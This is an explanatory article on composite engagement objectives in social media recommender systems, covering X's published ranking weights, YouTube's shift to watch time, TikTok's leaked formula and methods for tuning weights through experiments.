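# Composite engagement objectives in recommender systems and their effects on what people see

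## What does a feed optimise, and why does it combine several measures?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that an app such as Instagram, X or TikTok shows people. On the large services, software called a recommender system picks and orders the posts for each person. It gives each post a number, called a ranking score, for that user and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. The order matters because most people never reach the bottom. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

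The score is based mainly on engagement, which means any measured action a user takes on a post, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share, or time spent looking. Companies want people to come back and see advertisements, and they use engagement as a proxy metric, an easily measured substitute for something harder to measure. A target that combines several proxies is called a composite objective. People often argue about whether composite objectives promote hostile or misleading material, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing how a feed is assembled and which of a company's targets is being discussed.

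### From a pool of posts to a screen

A feed first collects candidate posts. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, covers posts from accounts that a person follows. The system gathers all of these posts, removes those that break Instagram's rules, and uses a small, fast model to select about 700. This model need not be very accurate, because a slower, better model then orders the posts it selects. Suggested posts from accounts the person doesn't follow come through a separate system, which draws on a portion of Instagram's public content, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

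That better model predicts how the user will react to each remaining post. X put the code for its main feed online in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and the accompanying description lists fifteen such predictions (X, 2026). They include the chance that the user will like, reply to or repost the post, visit the author's profile, or pause over the post. Four of the fifteen are predictions of negative reactions, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. Instagram's more detailed list includes the chance that the user will swipe through a whole set of photos, turn on a video's sound, send the post to a friend or skip it.

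All these predictions are based on past behaviour, in effect on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor, but they are useful in aggregate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

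X then multiplies each prediction by a weight that sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results to get the ranking score. Instagram computes what it calls a relevance score for about 500 posts and sorts by it. X's model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so sorting alone could give a user who often likes one author a screen full of that author. A further step lowers the scores of repeated authors, another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and a final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts. These steps and the weights are still separate from the model that makes the predictions, although X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

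Ranking by engagement is also how a feed finds what people enjoy. According to YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, its recommendations in 2008 were a single popularity page shown to everybody, and few people watched the videos on it. The post reports that personal recommendations had since come to account for more viewing than subscriptions or searches. A tennis fan might get jazz videos because other people who watched the same tennis videos liked jazz. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in experiments comparing ranked feeds with unranked ones, ranking typically raises the long-run number of daily users by somewhere between 1% and 9%, and time spent by at least 10%. These figures do not measure enjoyment, because people also return out of habit, but they make it hard to believe that ranked feeds mostly show people things they would rather not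 see.

The whole process produces exposure, which is what the feed shows a user, regardless of how the user responds. Exposure and engagement can differ widely. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's recent uploads. Staff found in the logs that YouTube had recommended the uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing, PPC Land reported in September 2026.

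Amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives a post compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is usually a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Such a feed favours whoever posts most often, and companies define it differently. Cunningham mentions a 2018 Facebook experiment in which the "chronological" feed kept its rules for variety and still bumped posts that had new comments. The comparison is also odd for suggested posts from strangers, because a chronological feed would not show them at all, so any exposure they get counts as amplification.

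### Three levels of objective

A feed has objectives at different levels. Top-level goals are the slow-moving measures that a company and its investors use to judge the business. Meta, for example, counts the people who use at least one of its apps on a given day. This count averaged 3.60 billion in June 2026 (Meta, 2026), and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives a figure of 3.64 billion in the following quarter's results. Cunningham observes that most listed platforms publish a count of active users as their only non-financial figure, and he knows of none that publishes its total engagement.

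A single change to the ranking system needs a quicker test, usually an A/B test, in which the company gives the changed version to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. It measures the number of sessions (continuous visits to the app), the time people spend, and retention (the share of users who come back after a set time). In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that the company's largest single improvement so far to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, raised sessions on Instagram by 15 basis points (0.15%).

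Engagement affects a feed through the ranking score for each post and user, a level below business results and experiments.

Why not rank posts directly by their effect on daily users? The signal is too slow, for one thing. Someone who looks at 200 posts today gives the company one relevant fact tomorrow, namely that they came back or did not, and an engineer would have to share out that fact among 200 posts, a friend's message and a delayed train. It is also too faint. Suppose 80% of users return the next day, and a better ranking raises that share by the same 0.15%, to 80.12%. The usual rule of thumb for sizing an experiment (sixteen times the variance, divided by the square of the difference) gives

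16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0012² ≈ 1.8 million

people in each group before the company could reliably tell the change from chance. Cleverer statistics bring the number down. A service with billions of users can afford such a test for a whole ranking system, but not for every post that someone uploads. This is why Cunningham says that nobody ever observes a post's effect on retention directly and that companies can only infer it from experiments. Engagement, by contrast, gives an answer for each post within seconds.

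The gap between levels explains some of the confusion in public debate. A critic who says a platform ranks by engagement and an executive who says the company cares about the long term may both be right, because they are talking about different numbers. Cunningham thinks most company leaders would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users. He adds that outsiders can rarely check this, because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction. He also says teams often get engagement targets simply because engagement is easier to measure.

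The levels overlap. For example, Instagram predicts how likely the first post in the feed is to keep the user spending time there for the rest of the session. Here Meta uses an experiment-level measure to help rank a single post.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube is the standard example of a proxy going wrong, partly because its staff have discussed it openly. Around 2011 its engineers set their machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that the team then noticed people were hopping from one video to another instead of finishing long ones.

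A click records only that a viewer chose to open a video, so a good thumbnail (the still picture that advertises a video) can attract clicks even when the video is poor. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, who clicks on several promising thumbnails and each time finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. Under the old measure, which counted clicks, these bad recommendations scored higher than a good one, because the fan would have clicked only once if the first video had shown the highlights.

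In 2012 YouTube switched its recommendation target to watch time. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, its announcement to creators, acknowledged that the earlier system had favoured videos that attracted clicks over those that held viewers. The new target counted both the minutes spent on a video and the viewing that followed, so a suggestion did well if it led to a longer session. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change. Watch time rose, which the company took as a sign that viewers were happier. This is weak evidence, because a system optimised for watch time would be expected to increase it whether or not viewers were happier.

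Creators had already begun to edit their videos to suit how YouTube measured viewing. Some made videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire. Narayanan suspects something similar happened at TikTok, where watching a video to the end counts heavily and clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate after the company lifted its limit on length.

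Watch time also counts regretted minutes the same as good ones. In the interview that PPC Land covered, Beaupré gives the example of a viewer who stays for a payoff that never comes. YouTube therefore added surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only time on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model predicts what the rest would have said, and the company holds back some real answers to check the predictions. Satisfaction is not a reliable measure of accuracy, because some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore brought in human evaluators to judge quality and trained models to extend their judgements to the whole site.

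When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. The company gives no details of the test. If the result is right, ranking each video on its predicted reactions had not maximised even watch time.

### Goodhart's law and the case for several measures

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in the 1970s when writing about monetary policy. The common version says that once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure.

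Ranking by a proxy does some damage even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose a video's proxy score equals its real worth to the viewer plus an error, and that worth and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a feed shows only the highest-scoring videos, on average half of their lead over the average video comes from worth and half from error. Because a feed shows a tiny fraction of what is available, it keeps selecting from the range of scores where the proxy overstates worth the most.

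The rest of the damage comes from people who learn what the score favours. Cunningham describes a world where honest publishers choose their most clickable true headlines, while dishonest publishers choose the most clickable headlines they can imagine, true or false. The most clickable headlines are then false more often than average. Readers grow warier, but because an intriguing headline is sometimes true, they still have some reason to click.

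Combining several measures helps with both problems. In the bell-curve example, averaging four proxies with unrelated errors raises the share of the lead that reflects real worth from a half to four fifths. Cheating also becomes harder, because a thumbnail that attracts a click does not by itself lead to a long viewing, a share and a good rating.

But the errors are related, because clicks, likes, replies and viewing time all record immediate reactions. If the proxies share half of their error variance, four of them reach only about 62%, and adding more of the same kind never gets past two thirds. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples on their looks, which would get us "delicious-looking and bland-tasting apples". Engagement works well for a joke or a picture, because most of its value is apparent at once. It works less well for a factual claim, because what matters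 is whether the claim is true, and readers usually can't tell that when they click.

To get past that ceiling, a company needs measures with different faults, such as survey answers or quality ratings. YouTube took roughly this approach. These measures cost more to collect than engagement data, and the company still has to decide how much weight each should get relative to a click. Any measure with a large enough weight becomes a target in its own right, and the best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 change to its weights.

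## How do several predictions become one ranking?

Most large feeds combine their predictions as X does, in a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights. Reports and blocks have negative weights, so a post this viewer is likely to report moves down the feed. Facebook's 2018 points system and TikTok's formula have the same basic form. If the predictions are accurate, the score is the number of points the post would earn on average from viewers like this one, where each action earns points equal to its weight.

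### A worked example with Twitter's weights

Twitter, since renamed X, released much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had previously published its formula for combining predictions into a ranking. Twitter changed the formula's weights often, so it kept them in a file separate from the code and had to publish that file as well to reveal them.

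According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Negative feedback, such as marking a tweet as uninteresting, had a weight of −74, and a report had a weight of −369. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool built on the formula, has the same figures for likes and replies and gives the number of predicted actions as fifteen.

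Take two posts that compete for the top of one person's feed. The probabilities here are invented, and the weights are Twitter's.

| Action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
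| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Score** | | | **0.19** | | **0.50** |

Post B ranks above Post A by a wide margin, even though this viewer is more than twice as likely to like Post A and might report Post B.

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate between actions. With replies weighted at 13.5 and likes at 0.5, one extra expected reply is worth 27 extra expected likes. A reply that the author engages with is worth 150 likes, and it takes 738 expected likes to make up for one expected report. Post B's lead of 2.5 percentage points on ordinary replies is therefore worth 67.5 points of like probability, which outweighs Post A's lead of six points on likes.

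Now suppose an engineer cuts the two reply weights to 1 and 5 and changes nothing else. Post A scores 0.06 and Post B scores −0.01, so the order reverses. The predictions are the same as before, but the predicted replies to Post B no longer outweigh its 1-in-5,000 chance of a report.

Twitter seems to have made a milder change of this kind soon after the release. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites an early reading of the file by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Narayanan noted that Twitter had since updated the file once, and in lists made from the updated file a reply is worth 13.5 retweets. If Allen read the first version correctly, one edit halved the value of a reply. In the example above, that would have lowered Post B's score from 0.91 to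 0.50.

The ranking depends on which actions the formula includes as well as how it weights them. Twitter's 2023 formula did not appear to predict whether the viewer would pause over a tweet. Narayanan approved of this, because people slow down to stare at trashy posts they would never share. He also saw the high weight on negative feedback as a good sign, because it meant users could improve their own feeds by spending time marking what they disliked.

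### Why a large weight may have little influence

Reports probably didn't dominate the ranking of Twitter's feed, despite their weight of −369, because people rarely report anything. If a typical tweet had a 0.01% chance of being reported, the report term subtracted about 0.037 points from its score, less than the 0.05 points that a 10% chance of a like added.

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, describes a comment in the ranking code that X published in August 2026. According to the comment, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20 in that code, forty times the 0.5 given to a like. Suppose the average post has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance that the viewer copies the link. Each action then contributes 0.02 points, so the larger weight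 only offsets how rarely people copy links.

A feed's order depends on differences between scores, so an action's influence depends on how much its predictions vary from post to post, as well as on its weight. If every post had the same 4% chance of a like, likes would add the same amount to every score and would not affect the order, whatever their weight. A rough measure of an action's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of its predictions among the posts competing for a place. For example, if the spread is 3 percentage points for likes, 1 for replies and 0.01 for reports, Twitter's weights give 0.015 for likes, 0.135 for replies and 0.037 for reports. Replies then have more than three times the influence of reports, even though the report weight is 27 times the reply weight.

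The spread of predictions also differs between users. Reply predictions are all close to zero for someone who never replies, so they hardly affect the order, but they range widely for someone who argues online every evening, and the same weight of 13.5 can then determine most of the feed's order. Even when a company uses the same weights for everyone, different users' feeds therefore depend on different actions.

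People often misread the weights. After the August release, many repeated that "one report cancels out 468 likes", a figure that comes from dividing X's new report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed walk through the code, calls this wrong because the score uses the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of people who already have. Reporting a post therefore doesn't subtract 234 points from its score in other people's feeds. People who coordinate their reports might still do harm in other ways, such as through the data X uses to train its model or through its moderation systems.

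Across many viewers, sorting by this score still gives up as many as 468 expected likes to avoid one expected report, whatever X's reasons for choosing the two weights. If a company enlarges a weight because an action is rare, the ranking also gives up more of the other actions to gain or avoid each instance of that one.

Multiplying a post's score does not necessarily multiply its reach by the same factor. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by a factor of two to four, and Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. In the example, if the author of Post A subscribes and gets a factor of two, the post scores 0.39 and still loses to Post B. With a factor of four, it scores 0.77 and wins. The effect on reach depends on how close the competing posts' scores are in millions of separate feeds, and on how people then respond. Only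 the company can measure that effect, by running an A/B test.

### Products, limits and the Pareto frontier

In mathematics, scalarisation means turning several measures into a single number. The most common method is a weighted sum, but it can never pick some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights.

Suppose three videos compete for one slot, and the company scores each from 0 to 10 on how many replies it will attract and how satisfied viewers will be. A quarrel gets (10, 0), a lecture gets (0, 10) and an interview gets (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto frontier, which means that no available alternative to any of them is better on one measure and at least as good on the rest.

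If replies have a weight of *a* and satisfaction a weight of *b*, with neither negative and at least one above zero, the quarrel scores 10*a*, the lecture 10*b*, and the interview 4*a* + 4*b*. The larger of 10*a* and 10*b* is at least their average, 5*a* + 5*b*, which always exceeds 4*a* + 4*b*. So no choice of weights puts the interview first. On a graph, the straight line from the quarrel to the lecture passes through (5, 5), and the interview lies below it. An interview worth (6, 6) would rank first with equal weights. In general, a weighted sum can put an item first where the frontier bulges outward, but not where it curves inward.

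A company that cares only about totals loses nothing by this, because a feed that alternates quarrels and lectures averages (5, 5), which beats the interview on both measures. It does lose if each video has to be tolerable by itself. A video that scores zero for satisfaction might make the viewer close the app before seeing the lecture that would have raised the average.

Multiplying the measures avoids the problem. The quarrel and the lecture then score 10 × 0 = 0, and the interview scores 4 × 4 = 16. In a product formula the weights become exponents:

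score = P(like)^*a* × P(reply)^*b*

Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, so the exchange rates apply to proportional changes. With equal exponents, doubling the chance of a reply raises the score as much as doubling the chance of a like, however rare replies are, so the engineer no longer has to inflate the weights of rare actions.

Multiplying predictions has its own weaknesses. One very low prediction can give a post a low score even when its other predictions are high, as with a weather warning that many people want to read but few would reply to. Small errors in small probabilities also matter more. If a model predicts a 0.02% chance of a reply when the true chance is 0.01%, the error doubles the score when the exponent is 1, but adds only about a thousandth of a point to Twitter's weighted sum. A product also has to include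 reports as the chance that the viewer will not report the post, which is so close to 1 for nearly every post that it needs a very large exponent to have any effect.

Another approach is to maximise one measure and set a limit on another. If the company requires a satisfaction score of at least 3 and ranks the videos that pass by replies, the interview comes first. A limit is also easier to debate than a weight, because people outside the engineering team can judge whether one report per 10,000 views is acceptable, while hardly anyone can judge whether a weight of −369 is right.

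A limit can be enforced with a weight. Suppose the company wants as many replies as possible across the whole feed while keeping total reports under a cap. It can sort posts by expected replies minus a penalty times expected reports, and raise the penalty until reports fall to the cap. Apart from ties, this gives the most expected replies that the cap allows. The penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a negative weight on reports. If users begin to post more offensive material, reports rise under a fixed weight, whereas under a fixed cap the company has to raise the penalty to keep them down.

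The frontier also helps separate changes that need a judgement from changes that don't. Better predictions can increase both replies and satisfaction. Once engineers have improved the predictions as far as they can, and the weights aren't wasteful, getting more of one means accepting less of the other. An experiment can measure how much less, but people have to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

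### EdgeRank and YouTube's multitask ranker

Facebook's early formula, EdgeRank, which the company described at its 2010 developer conference, relied very little on prediction. Facebook called every interaction with an item, such as a comment, a like or a tag, an edge. For each edge, the formula multiplied three numbers: the affinity between the viewer and the person who had interacted, a weight for the type of interaction, and a factor that shrank as the interaction aged. The item's score was the sum of these products over all its edges.

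As an example with invented numbers, suppose a comment has a weight of 4 and a like has a weight of 1. A close friend (affinity 0.9) commented on a photo some hours ago, and the age factor has since fallen to 0.5. That edge contributes 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8. Three acquaintances (affinity 0.2) have just liked the photo, so their age factor is still 1. Each like contributes 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which adds 0.6 in total and brings the photo's score to 2.4. Another comment from anyone the viewer knows would raise the score.

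EdgeRank added up actions people had already taken. In such a system, it is roughly right to say that one comment is worth four likes, which may be why people still read modern weights that way. Facebook later moved to machine-learned predictions, which can rank a post that nobody has interacted with yet.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes the system that ranked the suggestions beside a playing YouTube video. One neural network predicted several kinds of behaviour, some related to engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and others to satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. A single network takes less computation to run than a separate one for each behaviour, but the predictions can interfere with each other during training, because a pattern that helps to predict clicks may be useless or misleading for predicting likes. To reduce this interference,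 the YouTube team split part of the network into several smaller ones, called experts, and the network learned a different combination of their outputs for each prediction.

The team also corrected a bias in the training data. Viewers click on the top suggestion partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on clicks learns to favour whatever the previous version placed there. The team trained a small side network to estimate the effect of position, and left position out when ranking new videos. This bias matters for any composite objective, because a weight multiplies a prediction's bias along with its information.

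YouTube combined the predictions in a weighted product whose weights engineers set by hand. Although the network had learned from an enormous record of viewing, people decided how heavily a dismissal should count against clicks.

### What X has published

X's current ranker has the same division of labour. On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the feed's code within a week and again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code appeared on 20 January without the numerical weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers found it of little use for understanding how the service works.

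A larger release followed on 15 May. It added a program that outsiders could run from start to finish, with a small trained model of two layers, but again no numerical weights, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The predictions come from one transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. X adapted it from the design of its Grok-1 chatbot model, and it replaced the hundreds of hand-designed inputs that Twitter's 2023 system used. The May code still uses a weighted sum, and engineers still set the weights, according to Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter by an engineer who had assumed that the sum was gone too.

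Sources differ on how many actions the transformer predicts. X's description lists 15. SkillsMP's *x-algo-engagement*, a reference guide to the code, counts 19, including viewing time. Machine Learning At Scale counted 22 weighted actions in May, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found about 60 predictions in the August version. Some of the increase comes from counting actions separately rather than from adding new ones. A copy of the formula from before the May release, in *Scoring and ranking*, already has separate terms for sharing by private message and by copied link, which X's summary combines as "share".

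*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the numbers finally came out on 13 August 2026. The table sets Foreground Digital's list of them beside Twitter's weights from 2023. The last column shows the weights in early December, taken from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. A dash means the source has no figure.

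| Action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to a mutual follower's original post | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Send by private message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Click | – | 0.4 | 0.274 |
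| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because doubling every weight would leave the order unchanged. An ordinary reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and ten in August 2026. Mick presents the December penalty for "not interested" as heavier than before, and it is 29% heavier than August's, but X raised the weight of a like by 42% over the same months. The penalty therefore fell from 86 likes to 79, while it rose from 2.2 copied links to 2.8, so whether X has become stricter about unwanted posts depends on which action the penalty is compared with.

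Viewing time, which was apparently missing from the formula in 2023, now has a weight of 0.004 per second. If the model expects a viewer to spend five seconds longer on one post than on another, the longer view adds 0.02 points, as much as a 4% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calculates that it would take 125 seconds to match a certain like, but this comparison makes the weight look negligible because the typical chance of a like is a few per cent. These figures assume that the model predicts viewing time in plain seconds, which can't be confirmed from the public weights alone.

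The weight given to a reply now depends on who wrote the post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, reported in July that X had begun to favour posts by people whom the viewer follows and who follow the viewer back. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by these mutual followers. This bonus is still multiplied by the predicted probability of a reply, so in the earlier example Post A would gain 0.075 points and Post B, to which the viewer is six times as likely to reply, would gain 0.45. A friend's holiday photo would gain almost nothing if the viewer was likely to enjoy it without replying.

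*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that X makes after the sum, which can matter as much as the weights. A post whose negative terms outweigh its positive ones gets a tiny score just above zero, below every other post. Keeping the score positive also prevents the next steps, which multiply scores by fractions, from moving such a post up. A 25% discount, for example, would raise a score of −0.04 to −0.03. When a batch contains several posts by the same author, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. Posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts by accounts the viewer does follow.

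With the August weights, Post A scores 0.075 and Post B scores 0.123. If Post B comes from a stranger, its score drops to 0.092, still above Post A's. If it is also that stranger's second post in the batch, its score drops to 0.058, and Post A ranks higher.

Two further steps adjust the ranking in ways that scoring each post separately cannot. One can move a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place to gather data on how people respond to it. The other selects a varied set of posts by weighing each post's score against its similarity to the others. X sets this balance at 0.65, where 1 would mean selecting by score alone.

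In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said in August that it wanted people to be able to answer for themselves why they see particular content. The published weights aren't enough for that. Engineers also use "weights" for the millions of internal numbers that a neural network learns in training, and X has not released those for its full-size model. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, adds that X also withheld the instructions for the AI system that classifies posts, the method for building a user's history, and several of the cutoffs for hiding posts, which appear in the code as a dummy value of 9.99. An outsider can therefore see how much weight X gives a reply but can't calculate the model's estimate of how likely a given person is to reply to a given post, and the score needs both.

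Publishing the weights is still useful. Narayanan argued in 2023 that how a platform defines and weighs engagement is an essential part of transparency, and that platforms can release this information without releasing any code. Publishing the weights also lets people track how they change. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its description of the label implies that these posts earn no points for predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick can't confirm that the rule is in force. If it is, X counts a reply as worth up to twenty points on other posts but nothing on posts that fish for replies.

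In Mick's record, the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes are increases in magnitude of exactly 10%, and the latest is 5%. Those round percentages suggest that someone at X is adjusting the weight by hand and observing the effects.

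## How are the weights chosen to raise daily users and time spent?

Companies usually judge a change to a weight by its effect on their top-level goals, above all the number of daily users, but they seldom publish how they get from such a goal to a particular weight. The best-known account comes from a leaked internal TikTok document, "TikTok Algo 101", which Ben Smith, a columnist at the New York Times, reported on in December 2021. Engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the feed to nontechnical colleagues, and a TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that it was genuine.

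### TikTok's route from goal to formula

Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, lists four aims for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". The company's "ultimate goal", as quoted in Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is*, was to add daily active users, and it chose to optimise retention and time spent to do that. A flowchart in the document, described in *What Makes TikTok Tick*, links these two measures to things the company could influence more directly, including interactions such as likes and comments, and video quality, which TikTok judged by how often creators uploaded and whether they could make money.

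The document then gives a formula for scoring a video for a particular user:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets each P as the predicted chance of an action, E as the estimated viewing time, and each V as the value TikTok places on the action. Under this interpretation, the formula is a weighted sum like X's, and the Vs are its weights.

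The formula does not include retention or daily users. All four terms describe what a viewer does with a single video, so the company's goals can affect the score only through the weights (the Vs), and the leak did not include their values. Gizmodo quotes the document's warning that the equation is "highly simplified". TikTok's engineers described possible adjustments to prevent boredom, such as raising videos by creators the user had watched before and lowering categories the user had already seen that day. TikTok also penalised videos that openly asked for likes.

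Little of this was unique to TikTok. The same formula had been circulating on Chinese websites since January 2021 in a guide apparently about Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, according to a report quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reported that Douyin launched a website about its algorithm in March 2025. Pandaily reported that the website describes a similar calculation.

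### Tuning by experiment

Employees usually set the weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that staff rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

Suppose a team suspects that its feed gives comments too little weight. It first tries several larger weights on records of past behaviour and discards those that make the ranking obviously worse. It then runs an A/B test of the most promising version, often for two weeks, and looks at sessions, time spent and retention. It also checks guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse, such as revenue or the number of reports. If the main measures have risen by more than chance would explain and no guardrail has got worse, the team gives everyone the new weights and uses them as the baseline for the next test.

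ShareChat, an Indian social media company, used a version of this procedure before it developed an automatic one. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company searched past data for the weights whose scores correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of live experiments. The paper calls this effective but inefficient and costly.

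The weights are hard to test because there are so many possible combinations. ShareChat's system predicted nine kinds of behaviour, each with its own weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, so engineers can fix one, but trying just five values for each of the other eight still gives 390,625 combinations. No service has enough users to test each one properly. Some companies therefore automate part of the search with the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of random weight combinations, keeps the best performers, and picks the next batch from similar values.

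### Why a short test rarely detects retention

Even a test that compares only two versions can take a long time to show a change in retention. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed 2 million infrequent users of one of the company's largest recommendation services for five months and found that only about 2.3% of them, some 46,000 people, became frequent users. In a sample covering a longer period, users who became frequent users took a median of 14 weeks to do so. A two-week test would end before most of them had changed their habits.

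*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes another difficulty at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Return rates differ between weekdays and weekends, and between heavy and light users, regardless of the ranking.

Cai and colleagues treat a 0.01% improvement in retention as statistically significant on such apps. If 80% of users return the next day, the earlier rule of thumb for A/B tests implies that detecting a relative change of 0.01% from a single day's data would take about 400 million people in each group. Kuaishou's engineers instead measured the difference every day for more than 100 days.

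Most teams can't wait that long for every change, so they look for a surrogate, a faster measure that predicts the long-term outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure because heart attacks take years to appear. A surrogate has to respond to the recommendations, and raising it has to raise the long-term outcome.

Wang and colleagues tested candidate measures such as how many topics a user watched, how often they finished a video, and how soon they came back to the homepage. They trained a model on four weeks of behaviour to predict which infrequent users would be visiting often by the end of the five months. Given one user who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, the model picked the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among users who started out equally active, its accuracy fell to between 57% and 63%. The variety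 of topics and the time between visits to the homepage were the best predictors.

The team then put each measure into the reward, the number that the recommender learns to maximise. They measured variety with entropy, which is zero when someone watches a single topic and rises as their viewing spreads more evenly over more topics. They multiplied the usual reward for a video by *e* raised to five times the change in entropy that the video caused. If someone has watched nine videos on one topic and the tenth is on another, entropy rises from 0 to about 0.33 and the reward is multiplied by about five. After 99 videos on one topic, a video on another multiplies the reward by only 1.3. For the homepage, the reward became eleven times as large if the user returned there within a set time and watched something properly.

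A measure can predict frequent visits without causing them. People who return to the homepage quickly are, in a sense, already visiting often, so it isn't surprising that this measure did well. The live experiments are better evidence. Rewarding variety increased a proxy for long-term visiting, and the gain grew as the test went on. Rewarding homepage returns increased visits mainly among people who had previously come least often. Both results support using the surrogates on that service, though they can't show whether people were glad to visit more.

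### Treating the weights as something to learn

ShareChat's newer method removes much of the guesswork from choosing the weights. Jeunen and colleagues drew random weights for 4.5 million users and recorded their behaviour for three weeks. To estimate how a new set of weights would perform, they used everyone's results but counted users more heavily if their random weights were close to the new set. They could therefore assess many untried combinations with one round of data.

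If few people had weights close to a given set, that set can look excellent by luck. A search for the highest estimate would tend to find such sets, so ShareChat's engineers worked out a margin of error around each estimate and chose the weights with the highest lower bound. This favours sets with a lot of evidence behind them.

They also advise against drawing the random weights evenly from a fixed range. With eight weights, only about one draw in six would have all of them within the inner 80% of their ranges, so most of the data would come from fairly extreme combinations that the company is unlikely to adopt. Drawing from a bell curve around the current weights gives more data on modest changes.

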